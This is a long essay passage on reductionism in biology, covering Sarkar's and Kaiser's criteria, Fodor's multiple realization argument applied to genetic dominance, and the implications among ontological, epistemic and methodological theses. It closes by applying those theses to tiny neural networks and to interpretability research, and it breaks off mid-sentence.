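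Molecular biologists can explain the swap itself. An enzyme cuts both chains of the DNA in one chromosome. Other enzymes trim the cut ends so that single chains stick out, and one of these pairs with the matching sequence in the partner chromosome. The cell fills in the missing bases by copying the partner. Enzymes then cut and rejoin the entangled molecules. How they do this determines whether the two chromosomes exchange everything beyond that point or separate with only a short patch altered.

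This explanation clearly meets all three criteria, though it uses approximations such as treating atoms as hard balls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarkar holds that molecular biologists corrected classical genetics and filled a gap in it by working out the mechanism of recombination. Base pairing explains why chromosomes swap segments at matching points, so that neither usually loses genes. It also explains how a swap can fall in the middle of a gene, which could not happen if genes were indivisible, like beads on a string.

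Yet the molecules add little to the explanation of why the figure is 140. Calculating the original 10% from molecules would require knowing how often enzymes cut each stretch of DNA and how often a cut leads to a swap. Once the 10% and the 5% are given, the step to 14% is the same arithmetic as before, and someone with Kitcher's view of genetics could reasonably say that the enzymes are irrelevant to it.

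Molecules could matter more if there is interference, which means that one swap makes another nearby less likely, as happens in many organisms. If double swaps never happened, A and C would recombine in 150 offspring. If one swap made another only slightly less likely, the number would be just above 140. The geneticist can measure interference by counting the AbC and aBc plants, but the map doesn't explain it. Assuming no interference is a good approximation by Sarkar's standards, because the assumption is explicit, anyone can correct it by counting, and the error is at most 10 plants in 1,000 as long as swaps never make each other more likely.

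Which parts matter also depends on the question. Kaiser describes a similar argument in a 1970 paper by Stuart Kauffman, who pointed out that biologists break a cell into different parts when explaining how it makes proteins than when explaining how it divides. In the cross, the relevant parts are chromosome segments for someone asking about the 140 and enzymes for someone asking how a swap takes place, and neither set of parts is the correct one for all purposes.

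### Kaiser's three conditions

Kaiser examines current research to find out what biologists are doing when they explain something reductively, not whether reductionism is true. She finds that reductive explanations have three features, two of which she considers necessary and one only typical.

A reductive explanation uses only factors that are inside the system and at a lower level than whatever it explains. It also describes the system's parts in isolation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts Kaiser's view, this means apart from the complicated surroundings the parts originally had, not apart from all surroundings, which would be impossible. An enzyme in a test tube is isolated in this sense. The isolation condition suits systems whose parts work much the same way on their own as in the whole, so that a biologist can study them separately and then combine the results.

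By Kaiser's conditions, the map explanation of the cross is not reductive, though Sarkar considers it a typical reduction. The map doesn't represent loci as physical parts of the plant, so the explanation is not internal and has no physical parts to describe in isolation. It therefore fails two of the three conditions, and only one of the three is optional. Kaiser may be less strict than this result suggests, though. She calls Sarkar's recognition of other types besides strong reduction a valuable step, and, as Francese and Folguera point out, the genetic explanations that interest her concern the gene as a molecule.

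The chromosome explanation comes closer to counting as reductive under Kaiser's conditions than in Sarkar's own practice. Chromosomes are inside the plant and at a lower level than it, and Kaiser allows explanations that stop well above the molecular level. It is harder to judge whether the explanation meets her isolation condition. Without interference, the stretch of chromosome from A to B behaves the same way whatever happens between B and C, so a geneticist can work out each stretch separately and multiply the results. This is weaker than removing a stretch from the cell and studying it, but it provides much of what the isolation condition is meant to secure. When interference is strong, multiplying gives the wrong number, and the geneticist has to consider the chromosome as a whole.

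The molecular explanation is lower-level and internal, and it partly satisfies the isolation condition. Biochemists can purify many of the proteins involved and watch them work on DNA in a test tube. But where the cuts fall in a living cell depends on how the cell has packed its chromosomes and on many other proteins. A biologist can therefore mostly rely on parts in isolation to explain how a swap happens, but not to explain why swaps are common in one place and rare in another.

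| Explanation of the 14% | Sarkar's criteria | Kaiser's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Map of loci | Fundamentalism and abstract hierarchy | Lower-level at most |
| Chromosomes that swap segments | All three, on a literal reading | Lower-level and internal; roughly in isolation if there is no interference |
| Enzymes that cut and join DNA | All three | Lower-level and internal; in isolation for how swaps happen, less so for where |

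Neither test is simply stricter than the other. Sarkar accepts non-physical hierarchies, which Kaiser's conditions rule out. He also lets a strong reduction describe the parts as they behave inside the living cell, and such an explanation may fail Kaiser's isolation condition.

### Objections to Sarkar's account

Kaiser's most serious objection is to weak reduction. Every explanation picks out some factors as relevant and ignores the rest, so if giving priority to some factors is enough for a reduction, nearly every explanation is a reduction. She also thinks that biologists hardly ever aim for weak reductions.

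In Sarkar's defense, his wording requires more than a choice of factors, since they must come from a different realm and the rules of that realm must be sufficient. But as Kaiser points out, he says almost nothing about what makes one realm more fundamental than another until he discusses hierarchies, which belong to the other criteria. Sarkar himself conceded most of her point in 2008, when he wrote that all the potentially non-reductionist research strategies he had discussed met the requirement for weak reduction. This doesn't affect the verdicts on the cross, since all three explanations there involve a hierarchy.

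Kaiser also objects that Sarkar considers parts almost exclusively at the molecular level. The chromosome explanation is a good example of what he leaves out. But the spatial criterion doesn't refer to molecules, so he could fix this fault in how he applies it without changing the criterion itself. Her objection that he covers only genetics and molecular biology has a similar answer, since he says in *Types of reduction* that he means the analysis to apply to the natural sciences generally and that only his examples are limited.

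Sarkar wants his criteria to be compatible with any theory of explanation, including the theory that to explain something is to deduce it from laws. Kaiser also objects that this is hard to combine with his refusal to define reduction by logical form. The two seem compatible, however, because logical form might determine whether something is an explanation at all, while its assumptions about levels and parts determine whether it is a reductive one. Kaiser is more persuasive in objecting that Sarkar requires every explanation to contain a "derivation" and insists that he doesn't mean a logical one, but never makes clear what he does mean.

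Francese and Folguera argue that Sarkar draws too sharp a line between explaining traits by genes and explaining biology by physics. Molecular geneticists often do both at once. They equate the classical gene, which they know by the difference it makes to a trait, with a stretch of DNA, and they explain the trait by what the DNA codes for. This works for sickle-cell anemia, where a change at a single point in the DNA accounts for the disease, but much less well for depression. Sarkar considers it a confusion to equate the two concepts of the gene. Francese and Folguera reply that many biologists think of genes this way, and that an account of modern genetics should allow for this.

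They are probably right about the biologists, but their own account gives Sarkar a reason to distinguish the two. They arrange their levels by the flow of genetic information, from DNA to proteins to traits. They admit that DNA and proteins are at the same physical level and that the scheme leaves out cells, tissues and organs. Its levels contain physical things, but they aren't ordered from part to whole.

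The most radical response is Maclaurin's (2011) view that scientists would do better to drop "reduction" as a scientific concept. In *Against reduction*, a review of a later book by Sarkar, Maclaurin argues that the things Sarkar calls reductions are too different to belong in one classification, because some concern meanings, some concern knowledge and others concern what exists. Maclaurin still thinks it makes sense to sort the different uses of words like "function" and "information".

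Kaiser defends the concept of reduction against philosophers who had abandoned it. She points out that biologists still argue in their papers about when reductive methods are worth using and whether they can explain a given phenomenon reductively, so someone has to work out what they mean. This is a good reason for philosophers to study the word, but a weaker reason for anyone else to use it without saying which criterion they mean. The explanation of the cross would lose nothing if we replaced "reduces" with "explains by physical parts".

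### Has genetics been reduced?

Whether genetics has been reduced depends on which criterion one uses, and also on what is supposed to have been reduced to what.

By 1930, geneticists could use maps of loci to explain the proportions in which traits recombine. By the criterion of abstract hierarchy, this was a reduction of traits to genes, with genetics providing the reducing explanation, but it was not a reduction by the spatial criterion as Sarkar applies it. Molecular biologists could later explain recombination by DNA and enzymes, and Sarkar counts this as a strong reduction of principles of classical genetics. Under Kaiser's conditions, it is a reduction only to the extent that the enzymes behave in the cell as they do outside it.

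Someone who requires, as Ernest Nagel did, that the laws of genetics be deduced from a molecular theory will say that genetics hasn't been reduced. Schaffner thought that the deduction would eventually be achieved. Waters thought that a reduction didn't need one, because classical and molecular genetics both explain differences in traits by differences in genes.

Even a single molecule can raise the same difficulty, as protein folding shows. Hüttemann and Love, whose work Kaiser discusses, separate two questions about how a protein chain folds. The first is whether one can infer its final shape from the sequence of amino acids, and the second is whether the properties of the amino acids alone explain the folding. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, for example if the chain needs other proteins to help it fold. A biologist could then correctly report that reduction had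 succeeded in one sense and failed in the other. Brigandt and Love accept this consequence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and conclude that philosophers shouldn't assume there is a single notion of reduction to define.

Mixing up the criteria can have practical consequences. Sarkar accused supporters of the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, of mixing them up when they asked for public money. In a passage that Francese and Folguera quote, he says that they used the successes of molecular biology to support the idea that genes explain human traits. But those were mostly successes at explaining cells by their physical parts, which also include proteins, fats and sugars, and genes have no special status among them. Even if biologists could explain everything about a brain cell by its molecules, genes might still explain very little about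 who becomes depressed.

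## Does any one of the three theses imply another?

One thesis implies another if the second could not be false while the first is true, so a single consistent case in which the first holds and the second doesn't is enough to refute the implication. There are six possible implications among the three theses. Brigandt and Love, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deny that any straightforward ones hold, but they add that people often take some for granted. Most of the tempting arguments from one thesis to another become valid if someone supplies a missing premise, but that premise is usually the part that needs defending.

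### From ontological to epistemic: the example of dominance

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) accepted token physicalism, the claim that every event that any science studies is a physical event. He argued that this doesn't imply that the laws of every science reduce to the laws of physics, and he thought that many philosophers had become reductionists because they believed it did. According to Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, Fodor's opponent Jaegwon Kim agreed with him that everything studied by sciences other than physics is physically constituted or realized. They disagreed about whether those sciences have laws and explanations that don't reduce to physics.

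Dominance is a good test of whether ontological reductionism implies epistemic reductionism. Everything that happens in a round Rr seed is molecular activity. But to reduce genetics to a molecular theory, a biologist would have to define dominance in general in molecular terms. Warnecke (2026) points out in *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* that dominance isn't a property of a single gene or protein. It describes how two alleles interact in their effect on a particular trait, and they can do so in very different ways.

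One working copy of a gene may be enough, as with R in the round pea. One copy is evidently enough to color the flower too, though a different kind of molecule is involved. *Identification of Mendel's White Flower Character* traces the white flowers to a gene for a protein that controls pigment production. Mendel's white plants probably had one changed base in that gene.

A mutant allele can also be dominant because its product interferes with the normal allele's product. The gene TP53 codes for a protein that helps prevent cancer by switching on other genes, and the protein works in groups of four. *Integrating germline and tumor sequencing to improve hereditary cancer diagnosis and care* explains that some mutant versions can keep the group from attaching to DNA. Suppose that half of a cell's protein is mutant, that the groups form at random, and that one mutant member disables a group.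 The chance that all four members are normal is (½)⁴, so only one group in sixteen works, even though one of the cell's two alleles is normal.

For other genes, half the normal amount of protein is too little, so a person with one broken copy shows the effect, and the broken allele is dominant. This allele may have the same molecular fault as r, since neither yields a working protein, even though r is recessive. Of 61 loss-of-function disease mutations in *Protein interactions in human genetic diseases*, 37 were recessive and 24 were dominant.

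Nobody has a complete list of these mechanisms. Even "half is too little" may cover more than one mechanism. *High-dimensional single-cell phenotyping reveals extensive haploinsufficiency* describes two rival models. In one, the cell runs short of the protein; in the other, the shortage upsets the balance among proteins that have to fit together. According to *Autosomal allelic inactivation at loci with variable replication timing and dosage sensitivity*, biologists still don't know the mechanism for most human disease genes of this kind.

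A molecular definition of dominance would therefore say that one working copy is enough, or the mutant product disables the normal one, or half the normal amount is too little, or something else. Fodor wrote statements of this kind as

Sx ↔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Here S is a kind in a higher-level science, and each P is a kind in physics. In words, x is an S if and only if it is a P₁, a P₂, or any other P in the list. For dominance, the Ps would be the different molecular mechanisms.

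Like the list for the shift key, this list could be true of every case and still not name a kind of thing that has laws of its own. In Fodor's example, it is a law that sunlight falling on green plants makes them produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It follows that if sunlight falls on a green plant or there is friction, carbohydrates or heat will result, but nobody would call that a law.

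Mendel's three-to-one ratio is a simple rule that holds whatever makes the trait dominant. For pod shape in peas, for example, Feng and colleagues report that a recessive allele of either of two genes, P or V, can leave the pod without its tough lining. They can't tell which gene Mendel studied, because either would have given him the same ratio. Replacing "dominant" with the list of mechanisms would turn one rule into many separate rules.

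A law should also cover cases that haven't happened yet. Fodor's example is money, which people have exchanged as shells, dollar bills and signed checks. A law about money should apply to currencies that nobody has invented yet. Similarly, a new mutation might be dominant through a mechanism that nobody has described. A geneticist could establish that it was dominant by crossing plants and counting the offspring with each trait, long before anyone found the mechanism. The list of mechanisms joined by "or" in the molecular definition therefore has to stay open-ended.

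### Schaffner's reply

Schaffner replied that a reductionist needs to specify only one molecular situation from which the higher-level fact follows. In 1993 he gave a molecular definition of dominance along these lines. Adapted to the pea, the definition makes R dominant over r if and only if two copies of the intact DNA sequence produce the enzyme and a round seed, two copies of the interrupted sequence produce a wrinkled seed, and one copy of each produces the enzyme and a round seed.

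Brigandt and Love object that this kind of definition describes how one instance of dominance comes about. It doesn't apply to TP53, for example, because the sequences and proteins there are different. Leaving out the particular sequences and proteins would make the definition general, but the result would just be the classical definition of dominance, which doesn't mention molecules. In that definition, an allele is dominant over another if two copies of it produce one trait, two copies of the other allele produce a different trait, and one copy of each produces the first trait.

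Schaffner also pointed out that molecular biologists do study types, because many individuals can share a DNA sequence. He is right that the account of R and r applies to every pea with those two sequences. But it covers only the dominance of R over r, which is a much narrower type than dominance in general. His method provides a molecular account of each token of dominance, but the dispute was about whether a single account covers all dominance.

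Marcel Weber makes a similar defense of reductionism using chemotaxis, the movement of an organism toward or away from a chemical. Different organisms may do this by different mechanisms, but Weber argues that the differences don't affect the reductive explanation of how a particular organism does it. Brigandt and Love reply that biologists usually want to explain more than one organism. Developmental biologists, for example, closely study a handful of the more than a million animal species to learn how the others develop.

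### How much multiple realization proves

Fodor's argument damages theory reduction more than explanatory reduction. He wrote that the main point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the other sciences. He thought scientists could do this even where they could not match each higher-level kind to a physical one. Someone who explains each case of dominance by a separate molecular mechanism has done much of what Fodor thought reduction was for.

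Some philosophers also doubt that a unified explanation is always better. Kenneth Waters argues that a list of molecular cases can explain more than a single higher-level statement. Elliott Sober thinks each kind of explanation has merits, because the higher-level one covers more cases and the lower-level one accounts for the differences among them. These differences can affect treatment. A drug that supplied more of the normal protein might help someone who is ill because they make only half the usual amount, but it would probably do less for someone whose mutant protein disables the normal one.

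A lower-level explanation can also cover many of the cases at once. Many genes code for enzymes that work in a chain, with each enzyme using what the previous one made. As *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* recounts, Kacser and Burns explained dominance in such chains by the amount of control each enzyme has over the output. In a simplified model, a chain of n enzymes with activities e₁ to eₙ has the output

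J = 1 / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

If a chain has ten enzymes, each with an activity of 1, the output is 1/10. Halving the activity of one enzyme reduces the output to 1/11, a fall of only 9%, while removing that enzyme stops the chain. A hybrid with half the usual amount of one enzyme may therefore look normal.

This explains dominance in terms of parts, whether the chain makes starch or pigment. But it doesn't apply to TP53, where one protein disables another. The model therefore shortens the list without completing it. It also shows that the length of the list depends on the lower level one chooses, because cases that have nothing in common when described as particular molecules can have a lot in common when described as chains of enzymes.

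Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma for the higher-level sciences: either they aren't really independent of the lower-level ones, or they have no empirical laws, because things with nothing relevant in common are unlikely to obey a common law. Rosenberg rejects the dilemma because he thinks Shapiro overlooked the main source of multiple realization in nature, natural selection, which preserves whatever works regardless of how it is built. For dominance, a simpler answer is that chromosomes separate in the same way whatever the alleles do.

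Higher-level rules often have exceptions, and geneticists can sometimes explain these without going down to the molecules. Fodor expected scientists to explain such exceptions at a lower level, which Waters considers a point in favor of reductionism. One trait Mendel studied in peas was the position of the flowers, which in some plants are bunched at the top of a widened stem. This form is recessive, and its allele is called fa. In one cross, Feng and colleagues found that 32 of 397 plants had the recessive genotype but looked normal. They propose that two copies of the recessive allele of a second gene, Mfa, hide the effect of fa. If so, about one plant in sixteen, or 25 of the 397, should have both recessive pairs. Nobody has yet identified Mfa in molecular terms. Its molecules may eventually explain how it hides the effect, but Feng and colleagues could account for the exceptions by adding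 a locus.

### "Reducible in principle"

A defender of theory reduction can concede all this and still say, as Schaffner did, that genetics is reducible in principle, even if nobody can carry out the reduction. In their notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Brigandt and Love observe that he never gave an example of a higher-level statement that anyone could deduce from a molecular theory.

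Deducing even one such statement would require a molecular description of everything inside and outside the organism that affects whether it is true. Schaffner answered that the premises could include these circumstances. But no two situations are exactly alike in all their molecules, as Wimsatt's response to Schaffner makes clear. Biologists want to say that the same mechanism occurs in different surroundings, sometimes with different effects, so they have to treat situations as alike even when their molecules differ.

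The phrase "in principle" can also mean several things. It may mean only supervenience, B = f(P). Supervenience follows from ontological reductionism, but it is a claim about the world, not about anyone's knowledge.

It may mean that someone with unlimited memory and computing power could work out f. That is a further claim, because a function can exist without any method for calculating it. Even someone who had calculated the movements of every molecule in ten thousand peas would still have to notice that certain pairs of alleles have something in common. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who, at the end of history, finds a physical description that fits every exchange of money. He thinks that only going through all the exchanges could convince anyone that the description was correct.

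Finally, "in principle" may mean that biologists could one day give the derivation. This is a claim about knowledge, and the composition of peas does not guarantee that it is true.

The physicist Philip Anderson drew a related distinction in his 1972 article "More Is Different". As Morrison explains, he accepted that all matter, living and nonliving, obeys the same fundamental laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that scientists can therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Morrison contrasts him with the physicist Steven Weinberg, a reductionist who assumes that relatively few laws will provide all the information about both the parts and the systems they make up.

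In a later piece about the article (American Institute of Physics, 1991), Anderson emphasized broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects loses a symmetry that the forces between them have. A magnet is a standard example. In a simple model, the forces between its atoms favor no particular direction, but the atoms all line up in the same direction when the material is cool enough. Physicists who have seen a magnet can explain it by these forces, but they might never have thought to look for one if they had known only the forces.

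Biologists explained Mendel's traits by working from the traits down to the DNA. Feng and colleagues recorded the traits of hundreds of pea lines, such as soft pods, rather than predicting them from the DNA. They then looked for stretches of DNA associated with each trait. For the pod-shape gene P, this gave them a stretch of 8.3 million bases, which a cross between two lines narrowed to 0.92 million. That stretch contained ten candidate genes, and in one of them they found an allele that cuts the protein short.

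Their explanation of the soft pod is still reductive. Anderson's distinction lets us accept it while denying that anyone who knew only the molecules would have arrived at it. A supporter of constructionism could reply that computers keep improving, and that a good enough simulation of a pea would grow soft pods even if nobody had thought of them. That may be true, but the person running the simulation would still have to recognize that part of it was a pod.

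### From ontological to methodological

The fact that peas consist of molecules doesn't by itself imply that biologists ought to study molecules. Peas consisted of molecules in Mendel's time too, when nobody had the means to learn about heredity by studying them. The best way to study peas has changed since then, even though their composition has stayed the same.

Ernest Nagel made a similar point in *The Structure of Science* (1961). According to Brigandt and Love, he thought it useless to ask whether one science reduces to another without saying what stage each has reached, and he warned that attempting a reduction too early could hold a science back. Morgan's group would not have made its genetic maps if it had waited until the chemistry of the gene was known.

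Brigandt and Love describe the 19th-century physiologist Claude Bernard as committed to a form of ontological reductionism but cautious about the methodological kind, because of how reductionist methods affect the design of experiments. A physiologist has reason to be cautious, since removing an organ from an animal can change how the organ behaves.

Ontological reductionism implies methodological reductionism only if researchers also have the tools to make progress at the lower level and can find the answer to their question more easily there than elsewhere. Both conditions held for the wrinkled pea by the late 20th century, but neither did in 1866, when Mendel published his experiments.

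### From methodological to epistemic

Jason Robert, a philosopher who writes about developmental biology, argued in 2004 that researchers' continued success in finding molecular causes doesn't show that molecules explain everything. To find out what a gene does, researchers often disable it in some animals and compare them with others that are otherwise as similar as possible. Robert doesn't object to this method. But because the researchers hold everything else fixed, they can't learn from the experiment what everything else contributes.

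Suppose that the size of a trait, y, depends on the activity of a gene, g, and the condition of the surrounding cells, c, in this way:

y = g × c

If c is 1 in every animal, then y = g, and y will appear to depend only on the gene. Repeating the experiment won't change this. If g is instead kept at 1 while c varies, y will appear to depend only on the cells. If c is 0, disabling the gene doesn't change y.

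The cross with the bunched flowers is a real example. If a breeder worked only with plants that have a dominant Mfa allele, two copies of fa would seem enough to bunch the flowers. Feng and colleagues found evidence of Mfa because the plants in their cross also differed at that locus. But the example supports only part of Robert's argument, because the hidden factor was another gene, and Robert is also concerned with causes above the molecular level, such as cells and the whole organism.

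A reductionist can answer that researchers are free to vary the cells as well, and that cells consist of molecules anyway. Brigandt and Love consider the second point question-begging. The reductionist has to show that the cell's molecules explain the trait, and saying that the cell consists of molecules only restates ontological reductionism. But Robert has shown only that these experiments leave the matter open unless one adds that whatever the researchers held fixed makes no difference, or that they could explain its effects in the same way. He hasn't shown that any explanation has to go above the molecular level.

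Taking a system apart can provide evidence that simply combining the parts won't explain the whole, as research on EGF and its receptor did.

### From methodological to ontological

Taking things apart doesn't commit anyone to a view about what they consist of, either. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could grow into a complete but smaller larva. He came to believe that no machine could do this after being cut in half, and he became a vitalist. Driesch was wrong about vital forces, but he didn't contradict himself by using dissection to argue for them.

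The argument that no vital force exists because researchers have not found one is reasonable, but it relies on the extra premise that their methods would have detected one. A biologist who looks only for molecular causes will not report any other kind.

### From epistemic to ontological

Even if all the laws of biology followed from those of chemistry, this would not show that living things are nothing but chemicals unless the bridge laws stated identities rather than correlations. In the gas example, the bridge law was E = (3/2)kT. Many people would say that temperature simply is average kinetic energy, apart from the constant. But if temperature were something else that always stayed proportional to that energy, the equation would still be true, and the gas law would follow from it by the same algebra.

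Fodor makes this point about psychology. If the bridge laws mean only that two kinds of event always occur together, a dualist can accept them all and still deny that thoughts are physical events. The laws rule out dualism only if they are identities. Schaffner interpreted them this way. Ernest Nagel regarded reduction as a claim about knowledge and left open the question of what exists.

Explanatory reduction does not imply ontological reduction either. Even if a pea's molecules explained everything about it, the pea could still contain a vital force that had no effects. There would be no reason to believe in such a force, and hardly anyone would, but the explanations would not rule it out.

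Bishop Berkeley, the 18th-century philosopher, is a less convincing counterexample. The entry *Scientific Reduction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions him as a reductionist who opposed materialism. He thought that objects such as tables were nothing but ideas in the mind, so he rejected ontological reductionism only if it requires the things that make up an object to be physical.

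### From epistemic to methodological

Rosenberg advises looking for molecules because he thinks only molecules can explain something fully. This advice assumes that the best way to find an explanation is to start at the level it describes. The soft pods are a counterexample. The finished explanation is about a protein, but Feng and colleagues had to know which plants had soft pods before they could tell which of the many DNA differences mattered.

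Brigandt and Love say that Robert Boyle, the 17th-century chemist, held a version of epistemic reduction but used both reductionist and non-reductionist methods and had reservations about ontological reduction. He thought that one could explain the workings of an animal's body both mechanically and by the purposes of its organs.

### Evidence without implication

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Several of the theses support one another in this way, which is a much weaker relation than implication.

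If ontological reductionism is true, each trait has a molecular basis, which gives researchers a reason to look for molecular causes. Finding those causes is in turn evidence for ontological reductionism. If a vital force helped to wrinkle peas, one would expect a gap in the chain of molecular causes from the interrupted gene to the wrinkled seed. Biologists have traced nearly the whole chain without finding one.

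Past success is also some evidence for epistemic reductionism. A biologist who has seen molecular explanations of a hundred traits can reasonably expect one for the next. The strength of this evidence depends on how biologists chose those traits. Mendel chose traits that had two clearly distinct forms, and biologists have had much more trouble explaining traits such as depression. Experiments with a fixed background are weak evidence that only genes matter, because disabling an important gene would probably have an effect whether or not the background also mattered.

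Failure to reduce a theory is little evidence against ontological reductionism. If different molecules can produce the same trait, translating genetics into chemistry should be difficult even if organisms consist of nothing but molecules. Fodor further argues that finding a different physical mechanism in each case supports token physicalism just as well as finding the same one every time, as long as the mechanisms explain why the cases are alike at the higher level. Each new mechanism of dominance therefore makes dominance harder to define in molecular terms, but adds to the evidence that every case of it is molecular.

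## What do the three theses say about a neural network?

The three theses are easiest to apply to a network small enough to write on one line. The two networks below each have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. "Relu" replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged.

Sum network: relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Difference network: relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

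| x₁ | x₂ | Sum network | Difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Both networks compute what logicians call exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

### What a network consists of

The ontological thesis, that a network is nothing but its neurons, weights and calculations, is true almost by construction. The network's output is y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ is the weights, and f depends on the architecture, meaning the arrangement of neurons and connections. Two copies with the same architecture, weights and input therefore give the same output. Programmers know that a network contains nothing else because they wrote the program that runs it, whereas biologists had to discover that peas contain no vital force.

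The claim needs small qualifications in practice. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and the program around it often picks the word at random. Different computers can also round numbers differently. The claim still holds if the things that fix the output include the random numbers and the computer.

A stricter critic may ask whether a network has real parts at all. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, considers the objection that a network is usually just a mathematical description. A computer simulates it by multiplying tables of numbers, so no piece of the chip corresponds to a particular neuron. Rabiza replies that researchers can explain a computing system by what its components do and how they fit together, without describing the hardware. This seems right for interpretability, since the same weights give nearly the same answers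 on any suitable computer. But then the levels in a network usually form an abstract hierarchy rather than a spatial one.

It is harder to say whether features are parts. The molecules in a pea occupy separate places, but features in superposition share neurons. In the earlier example of three arrows on a sheet of paper, suppose the arrows stand for French, legal and medical text. A point one unit along the French arrow could represent French at strength 1, or French at strength 2 with legal and medical at strength 1 each, because one unit along all three arrows adds up to zero.

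If every text had only one of these properties, the recorded activations would fall on three lines running out from the center, and plotting them would show where the arrows point. If any two properties could occur together at any strength, the points would fill the sheet, and many other sets of three arrows would describe them equally well.

A researcher also can't change one of these features alone. Moving the point one unit along the French arrow lowers the legal and medical readings by ½ each. In a large network the arrows can be nearly at right angles, so these side effects are much smaller, but a network with more features than neurons can't avoid them completely.

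Someone who thinks parts must be separable could conclude that features are only a convenient way to describe activations, while someone who requires only that parts have mostly distinct effects could count features as parts. Ontological reductionism is true either way, because it doesn't require features to be parts.

What a feature represents may also depend on things outside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and call what it represents the content.

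Suppose one copy of the difference network takes its inputs from the two switches of a staircase lamp, and another takes them from the votes of two judges. An output of 1 means that the lamp is on in the first case and that the judges disagree in the second. Both copies have the same weights, so if the content depends on what the inputs are connected to, the weights alone don't determine it. Even the name "exclusive-or" depends on a convention. If everyone swapped the labels 0 and 1, the same network would detect matching inputs instead of differing ones.

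Philosophers disagree about what determines a representation's content. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including the inputs, the outputs, the training examples and the relation to other representations. If the training examples matter, someone who knows every weight but not how the network was trained might be unable to tell what one of its features represents. Supervenience still holds if the lower level includes the network's history and surroundings, just as it does for a stretch of DNA that counts as a gene only in the right setting.

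### Why bottom-up researchers leave the bottom

On a strict reading of methodological reductionism, researchers should study a network at its lowest level, which is the individual weights if we leave the hardware aside. But they can learn almost nothing from a single weight. In the sum network, all four weights on the inputs are 1, and each is informative only alongside the others.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note that a network's weights form one long list with no obvious division into parts. The architecture suggests some divisions, such as neurons, layers and attention heads (which move information from one word to another). According to Sharkey and colleagues, none of these works well. Heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span several layers.

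Bottom-up researchers therefore usually look for new units. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary. Rabiza describes how Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used one to break down the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who scored features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

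This is a step up from neurons, since each feature is a pattern across many of them, but it produced about eight times as many features as neurons. A biologist who moves up from molecules to cells has fewer, larger things to study, but a higher level in a network doesn't have to contain fewer or larger units.

Bushnaq and colleagues divided up the weights instead of the activations. They worked with a language model of 67 million weights, many of them in tables called matrices, and split each matrix into "rank-one" pieces. A rank-one piece measures one combination of the incoming numbers and sends the result onward in one fixed pattern. The first-layer weights of the tiny networks can be written this way:

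Sum network: (1, 1; 1, 1)

Difference network: (1, −1; −1, 1)

Each row contains the weights of one neuron. The piece in the sum network computes x₁ + x₂ and sends it to both neurons. The piece in the difference network computes x₁ − x₂ and sends it to one neuron unchanged and to the other with its sign reversed. So each set of four weights is a single piece with a simple function, which nobody would see by studying the weights one at a time.

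Bushnaq and colleagues searched for simple pieces that add up to the language model's original weights. They wanted as few pieces as possible to be needed at each point in a text, and the rest to be removable in any combination without changing the output. They allowed for 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices. About 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 at each point in a text. One piece is active on the word "it", and many extend across several attention heads.

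They only partly met the requirement about removing pieces. A brief search found a combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output moderately, and a longer search found combinations whose removal changed it drastically. They argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, because a search can exploit random interference that hardly ever matters, but they expect much more robustness is possible.

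These researchers start with components, but they use the model's behavior to choose them, since they count a component as unneeded only if removing it doesn't change the output. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should use behavior even more widely. For example, a pattern of unexpected failures can suggest which method a network uses before anyone looks inside.

Bottom-up research therefore requires only a weak methodological reductionism, the claim that taking a network apart is fruitful. This claim leaves open which parts to look for. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use the word "feature" for single neurons, for directions and for the nodes of a circuit, and this reflects a disagreement about the right level of analysis.

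### What "computes exclusive-or" adds to the weights

The epistemic thesis is that people can derive or explain a network's behavior from its parts. The derivation is routine for a single input, because anyone with the weights can calculate the output. Schaffner could promise such a derivation only in principle for genetics.

The parts also explain how the tiny networks compute exclusive-or. Without its second neuron, the sum network would give 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs in the table. The second neuron corrects the case where both inputs are 1. In the difference network, one neuron responds when only x₁ is 1, the other responds when only x₂ is 1, and the output adds their responses. This is a successful, though very small, explanatory reduction.

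Someone who knows all the weights still learns something from being told that both networks compute exclusive-or. The weights determine every output, but the description identifies what the two networks have in common, which makes exclusive-or another case of multiple realization. The description also helps explain what the networks could be used for. For example, either one could compute the last digit of the sum when a computer adds two binary digits.

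The weights also contain details that make no difference to the output. If we multiply every number inside the relus of the sum network by 10, including the −1, and divide the output weights by 10, every weight changes but the output stays the same for every input.

However, "computes exclusive-or" is exactly true only for the four inputs in the table. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum network gives

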